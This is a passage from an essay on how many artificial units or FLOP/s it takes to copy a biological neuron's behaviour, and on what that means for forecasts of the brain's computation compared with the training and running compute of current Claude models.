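Researchers who required less precision found that much simpler models worked. In 2003, Poirazi, Brannon and Mel published a two-layer model, with one layer for the dendritic branches and one for the cell body, that explained 94% of the variance in a simulated pyramidal neuron's output. *Dendrites and Efficiency* points out that studies of this kind fitted the firing rate averaged over time. In 2018, Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the changing voltage at the cell body of another simulated pyramidal neuron with over 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single nonlinearity to the total.

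The 2021 results agree with these older ones better than the headlines suggest. On familiar input, going from one layer to seven raised the explained share of voltage variance by only 3.4 percentage points. The extra layers helped far more on unfamiliar input, but a large part of the network's size still comes from requiring it to predict spike times to the millisecond.

That demand makes sense for the simulated neuron, which always gives the same spikes for the same input. Living neurons are less consistent, so a copy need not match a neuron more closely than the neuron's own responses to the same input match each other. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) reports that identical currents into the same neuron can produce markedly different bursts and spike rates. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) argues that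 models should predict the whole range of responses, because near the firing threshold the same stimulus sometimes makes a cell fire and sometimes doesn't.

Researchers could measure this limit by sending the same input to a living cell many times and testing how well the other responses predict each one. If the AUC were 0.98, a two-layer network would be good enough, and the 2021 threshold would require detail that the cell doesn't reproduce from one trial to the next. Both 2026 papers model mostly inhibitory neurons driven by an injected current, so neither gives this figure for a pyramidal neuron receiving thousands of synaptic inputs.

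Models of recorded brain activity usually use a much coarser time scale. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* counts spikes in squirrel monkeys in bins as short as 20 ms and describes this as high temporal resolution. Bin sizes are weak evidence of how precise the brain's timing must be, because experimenters choose them partly for convenience. But nobody has shown that cortical circuits need every neuron's spikes to be right to the millisecond, and the 2021 threshold is based on the assumption that they do.

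### Irving's two objections

Geoffrey Irving's objections would apply even if the network were the smallest that could copy the neuron. The first is that nobody tested how many neurons it takes to copy one artificial unit. If that also takes many, then needing 1,000 artificial units to copy one neuron doesn't show that neurons are more powerful.

Copying one artificial unit might well take many biological neurons. Suppose the unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the neurons have to reproduce it to within about 1% in 10 ms. A neuron that fires at most once in that time can signal only 0 or 1. A hundred neurons with carefully staggered thresholds could represent the value by the number that fire. If each neuron instead fired independently, with a probability equal to the value, it could take about 2,500. By the logic of the 2021 headlines, the artificial unit would then be 2,500 times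 as complex as the neuron, but the number is large because each kind of unit is bad at imitating the other. Irving was unsure how much of the factor of 1,000 this mismatch explains, but thought it could easily account for a factor of ten.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint from the Hebrew University, comes closest to the missing experiment. Its method, TwinProp, trains a simulated rat layer 5 cell on a task by using a deep-network copy of the cell to work out how to adjust the cell's synapses. The trained cell classified images and sounds much better than a perceptron (a single artificial unit with a threshold) or an integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved ten-bit parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones among ten inputs is odd. Removing the dendritic nonlinearities made the cell perform markedly worse.

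This is good evidence that dendrites perform useful computation and that the complexity found in 2021 isn't all noise, but it is much weaker evidence for the factor of 1,000. An artificial network can solve ten-bit parity with ten hidden threshold units and one output, so on that task the cell has matched 11 artificial units. It may be capable of more, but outperforming a single unit doesn't show that it is equivalent to 1,000. The preprint also doesn't report an attempt to build an artificial network out of neurons, which Irving's test requires.

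His second objection is that a network may need fewer units per neuron when it copies many neurons together. If 1,000 artificial units were needed to translate spikes into a form that an artificial network handles well, and each neuron then needed one more, copying one neuron would take 1,001 units. Copying 1,000 neurons would take 2,000 units, or two each, and copying a million would take almost exactly one each. An experiment on a single neuron would give the same result if every neuron needed its own 1,001 units.

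Liu, Mavor-Parker and Barry (2022), in *Functional Connectome*, copied whole simulated circuits. These circuits had four layers of 256 units, with a mixture of response functions and, in some versions, feedback and inhibition between neighbours. The best copy of the plain feedforward circuit also had four layers of 256 units. The best copy of the most complicated circuit was a recurrent network with eight layers, the most the search allowed. The copies therefore needed about one or two artificial units for each unit copied.

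This result gives Irving little support, because the circuits were made of simple artificial units, with firing rates instead of spikes and no dendrites. Copying each one took about one artificial unit from the start, so that number had no room to fall. The copies were also inexact, leaving about 15% of the variance unexplained for the simplest circuit and 29% for the most complicated.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Liu and colleagues simulated ten place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Each simulated cell added up 15 weighted inputs and applied a threshold, so ten artificial units could have copied all ten cells exactly. The search for a network to fit them settled on six layers of 256 units, or 1,536 units in total, because it selected for the lowest error after training rather than the smallest network that would do. The fitted network therefore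 had about 150 times as many units as the cells required.

In the preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning in a real neuron changes only the input weights of its equivalent network, while the deeper layers stay fixed. If neurons of the same type could share these fixed layers, a model of the brain would have far fewer parameters to learn. Sharing them wouldn't reduce the computation needed to run the model, because each neuron's inputs would still have to be processed separately through those layers.

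In a 2026 paper, Spieler and colleagues tested whether a neuron's internal complexity is only overhead, in which case the best artificial networks would presumably use the simplest units. They built networks of ELM neurons and divided a fixed number of parameters between more neurons and more complex ones. On a task of predicting the next character in Wikipedia text, the best network had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. With four times as many parameters for that layer, the best had 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each. Both memory counts are close to the 20 or so units that the copy of the cortical cell needed, though that may be a coincidence. The result covers one family of networks, but in that family moderately complex neurons made better use of the parameters than the simplest ones.

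### What the simulated neuron leaves out

Copying a real neuron could also take more computation than the small models use, because the neuron they copy is itself a simplified model. Its synapses have fixed strengths, so it can't learn. It has no slow internal changes such as those in gene expression, which living neurons may use to store information. It is also based on a rat cell, and human cells were harder to copy in the later comparison.

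Some of these omissions could be fixed with little extra computation. The simulation merges the input of about 10,000 synapses into 1,278 channels. Giving each synapse its own weight would bring the Branch-ELM to about 13,600 parameters and 2.7e7 FLOP/s, less than double the computation it uses now. Slow processes would add even less, since a program doesn't have to update them every millisecond. If each synapse needed 100 operations once a second to adjust its strength, learning would add only 1e6 FLOP/s per neuron.

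If learning took ten operations per synapse every millisecond, it would add 1e8 FLOP/s per neuron, several times the computation needed for the neuron's input-output behaviour. The 2021 experiment doesn't show whether real synapses do anything like this, because it only measured how a neuron with fixed synapses responds. But even at this rate, the whole brain would need only about 1e19 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the estimate based on the TCN.

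## Whether AI needs to reproduce what neurons do

All the brain estimates based on copied neurons, from 2e21 FLOP/s down to about 1e17, measure the computing needed to predict a neuron's spikes. Forecasters instead need to know how much computing a neuron contributes to seeing, talking or planning. Leaving learning aside, a copy that gets every spike right must include that contribution, so the computing the copy uses is an upper limit. The 2021 experiment doesn't show how far below that limit the contribution lies.

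### Predicting a neuron and using it

The commenter who had calculated 1e17 FLOP/s under Michael St Jules's forum post first objected that biological anchors doesn't assume anyone will build AI by simulating neurons. It estimates how large an artificial network must be to do what the brain does, so he thought the difficulty of simulating neurons was almost irrelevant. He compared the neuron to a falling leaf. Predicting exactly where a leaf will land takes an enormous amount of computation, but that doesn't make the leaf a more powerful computer than a laptop, and a random scatter around the spot directly below is good enough for practical purposes. Perhaps a neuron that adds up its inputs and fires with a probability that rises with the total would also be good enough in a brain-sized network that has to learn the same tasks as the brain.

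Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to simulate. He estimates how much computing power is enough to match the brain's performance, and he says his figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is not the one number "equivalent" to the brain. It is not a minimum either, since the most efficient way to do a task may look nothing like the brain's way. The large amount of computing needed to copy a neuron therefore raises his estimate only if models that need less computing leave out something that the brain's tasks depend on.

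In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, offered a closer comparison by using a part of a computer, the silicon transistor. Modelling one takes three equations with 22 parameters, and even that is a first approximation. In a chip, the transistor works as a switch that is either on or off. Copying a chip by simulating the currents in every transistor would take vastly more computation than the chip performs.

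Byrnes expects the gap to be especially wide for human intelligence. He thinks the cortex's learning algorithms need to be built from precise, simple operations, which are unlikely to match everything a neuron does. In his favourite paper on the subject, dendrites do little more than combine signals with ANDs and ORs. He makes an exception for microscopic worms, which have so few neurons (302 in the best-studied species) that every quirk of each cell may matter.

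St Jules replied that by a "more powerful" neuron he meant one that can compute a wider range of functions from the same inputs than an artificial unit can, so that a network would need fewer of them. He agreed with the commenter's restatement that nobody can repurpose the leaf to compute something else, but a neuron can act as an AND gate with one set of synaptic strengths, an OR gate with another, and something more complicated with others. If a single artificial unit could copy a neuron, the neuron would have no such extra range, so the difficulty of copying it is some evidence that the range exists.

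This is a good reply to the examples of the leaf and the hurricane. It works less well for the transistor, which is useful and reusable even though its function is far simpler than its physics.

Both eventually agreed that the evidence was weak. The commenter had expected neurons to be hard to simulate whatever they do, because nearly everything in biology is. For illustration, suppose a neuron with extra usable capacity is certain to be hard to copy, and one without it has a 90% chance of being hard to copy anyway. Someone who began with even odds that neurons have this extra capacity should raise that probability only to 53% on learning that they are hard to copy. If the 90% chance were 50% instead, the probability should rise to 67%. The opposite result would have been much more informative. The commenter said that if one artificial unit had been enough to copy a neuron, this would have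 ruled out roughly the top half of Cotra's range for the size of network required.

They were also discussing a neuron that seemed to need about 1,000 artificial units. The copy with 8,104 parameters, which came two years later, further weakens this already weak evidence.

### How much a dendritic tree can add

A neuron's shape also limits how much computation it can contribute, according to an argument that Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei. Dendritic branches merge on their way to the cell body, and each junction turns at least two signals into one, so a tree with 1,000 inputs has at most 999 junctions, however it branches. In Carlsmith's example, dendrites can therefore increase the computation a point neuron requires only about elevenfold.

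The small copies of the simulated neuron are within that limit. The 8,104-parameter model takes about six times as much computation to run as the 1,280-parameter integrate-and-fire model, when both process every synapse every millisecond. The agreement may be partly luck, since the small model also has memory units, which the tree argument doesn't cover.

The argument is weaker when the starting estimate counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one FLOP per spike, a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second needs 1,000 FLOP/s. But its dendritic subunits may need updating between spikes, because NMDA currents outlast the spikes that trigger them. Ten subunits that each take 10 FLOP every millisecond need 100,000 FLOP/s, 100 times the original figure, and a hundred subunits need 1,000 times the original. Updating them every 10 ms would cut these figures by a factor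 of ten, if the brain can tolerate timing that coarse.

The argument also assumes that signals travel only towards the cell body. In real pyramidal cells, spikes also spread back into the dendrites, where they help trigger calcium spikes. One of the experts Carlsmith consulted doubted the argument. But even the neuron with a hundred subunits needs only about 1e6 FLOP/s, about 20,000 times less than the seven-layer network.

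### Teaching one neuron a task

A more direct way to measure a single neuron's usable capacity is to train it on a task. Beniaguev and his co-authors proposed this, suggesting tasks such as classifying handwritten digits, and Carlsmith reports that Paul Christiano was sceptical.

The deep-network copy makes the experiment practical because the standard training algorithm for deep networks calculates every synapse's effect on the output at once. This calculation is slow in the detailed simulation, which consists of differential equations.

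In his thesis, Beniaguev freezes the copy and trains only a matrix W, which decides where on the dendritic tree each incoming fibre makes contact and how strong each contact is. Training looks for the W that minimises

Σ (y − f(Wᵀa))²

where a is the incoming spikes, y is the desired output and f is the frozen copy. The learned wiring then goes into the detailed simulation, to see whether the neuron itself does the task.

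Beniaguev tried this with XOR, in which the neuron should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a single threshold unit can't do it. In Beniaguev's test, 300 fibres carried the two inputs and a constant signal, and the inputs changed at random every 50 ms. The copy learned the task well. When he moved the wiring to the simulated neuron, the neuron fired at many of the right times but also when it should have been silent. He then added a penalty for high voltage during the silent periods, which seems to have reduced the false spikes, but he counted the second attempt as a failure too.

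Beniaguev suspects the cause is adversarial examples, inputs that exploit a network's errors. Training searches for any wiring that makes the copy give the right answer, including wiring that works only because the copy is wrong about the neuron. If he is right, an AUC of 0.99 on random input does not guarantee that the copy is accurate on the inputs a neuron would receive when doing something useful. He also says the copy may not have been good enough for this kind of input. He suggested training it on the inputs it had got wrong. Classifying digits and recognising speech remained proposals in the thesis.

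The simulated cell in the 2026 TwinProp preprint, also trained through a deep-network copy, got much further. It solved parity with ten inputs (XOR is parity with two) and classified images and sounds. So a single simulated neuron can learn tasks of this kind, but that doesn't show how much capacity the tasks require. Ten artificial units with no hidden layer, one for each digit, classify about nine in ten of the standard handwritten digits correctly. A neuron's score on digits would therefore mean little unless we also knew how many artificial units it takes to match that score.

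### Networks built from complex units

A more capable neuron may still be a poor use of computation, because the same amount of computation could run a larger number of simple units. Spieler and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2026 and found that moderately complex neurons did best at predicting Wikipedia text. They found the same pattern when networks had to add two spoken digits, received as spikes on 700 channels. Accuracy fell steeply both for networks with very few neurons and for networks with very simple ones.

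On the text task, the best design was still in the middle when FLOP or running time was fixed instead of the number of parameters. This matters here because forecasters count FLOP.

Their explanation treats each neuron's output as a useful signal plus an error. Let P be the total number of parameters, k the number inside each neuron and c the number used for its connections. The network then has N = P/(k + c) neurons, and the information they carry is

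½ Σ log₂(1 + s(k) × i^−β), summed over neurons i = 1 to N.

Here s(k) is the signal-to-error ratio, which grows with k up to a ceiling. The factor i^−β shrinks with each added neuron because later neurons partly repeat what earlier ones carry. Making neurons more complex increases every term in the sum but leaves fewer terms, so the best design uses neurons of intermediate complexity.

This gives St Jules some support, since at least in these networks the extra complexity is worth the added computation. But it also shows why nobody should estimate an AI's computing needs by multiplying the number of neurons in the brain by the complexity of each. A designer can use fewer complex units or a larger number of simple ones, and near the best mixture the choice makes only a modest difference.

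Complexity inside the neuron can also make up for poor wiring between neurons. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, compared networks whose neurons each received related inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies, with networks that had the same number of connections placed at random. The organised wiring gave better accuracy at every network size they tried, but its advantage shrank as they gave each neuron more memory units. At the highest settings, the advantage disappeared on spoken digits, but a small gap remained on hand gestures.

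AI developers can wire their networks however they choose, so a network's architecture may be able to provide some of what dendrites provide in the brain. This is a guess based on small experiments. Adorante and colleagues used one family of networks and a few classification tasks, and neither team trained a network close to the size of a current language model.

### What current models need

Today's leading AI models are built from simple units without dendrites, so the computation used to train them shows how far AI can get without copying neurons. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less than 1e26 FLOP each. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post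 on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage of training after a model learns to predict text.

In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and he uses a figure of 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. The table compares these numbers with the computation a brain would perform in the 1e9 seconds of Cotra's lifetime calculation, before she applies her factor of 1,000.

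| Calculation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Lifetime, brain at Carlsmith's median | 1e24 |
| Training, most Claude models of 2026 | under 1e26 |
| Training, Fable 5.0 (Nesov's figure) | 3e26 |
| Lifetime, brain of 8,104-parameter copies | 1.6e27 |
| Lifetime, brain of seven-layer networks | 2e30 |

Most of the Claude models therefore used at least 20,000 times less computation than the lifetime figure based on the seven-layer network. The gap is only about 16-fold for the figure based on the smaller copy, and all these estimates are too rough to conclude much from a gap that small.

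The computing power needed to run a model is more directly comparable to the brain estimates, because both are rates. Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters to produce each token, or word fragment. At two FLOP per parameter, that is 9e11 FLOP per token. A model producing 100 tokens a second would need about 9e13 FLOP/s, which is less than a tenth of Carlsmith's median and about 20 million times less than 2e21. Even if the guess were ten times too low, the result would still be below both figures.

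Models in this class write and debug software, solve scientific problems and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This work does not require 2e21 FLOP/s. The models' success at it doesn't show how much computation is enough for the things they still do badly.

Models like Claude also don't show how much computation the brain uses. They learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they don't have to control a body. The computation needed for an ability also depends heavily on the method. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes the low training figures to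 rapid progress in algorithms. Training Claude would have taken the same computation whether the brain's methods need the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s or 2e21.
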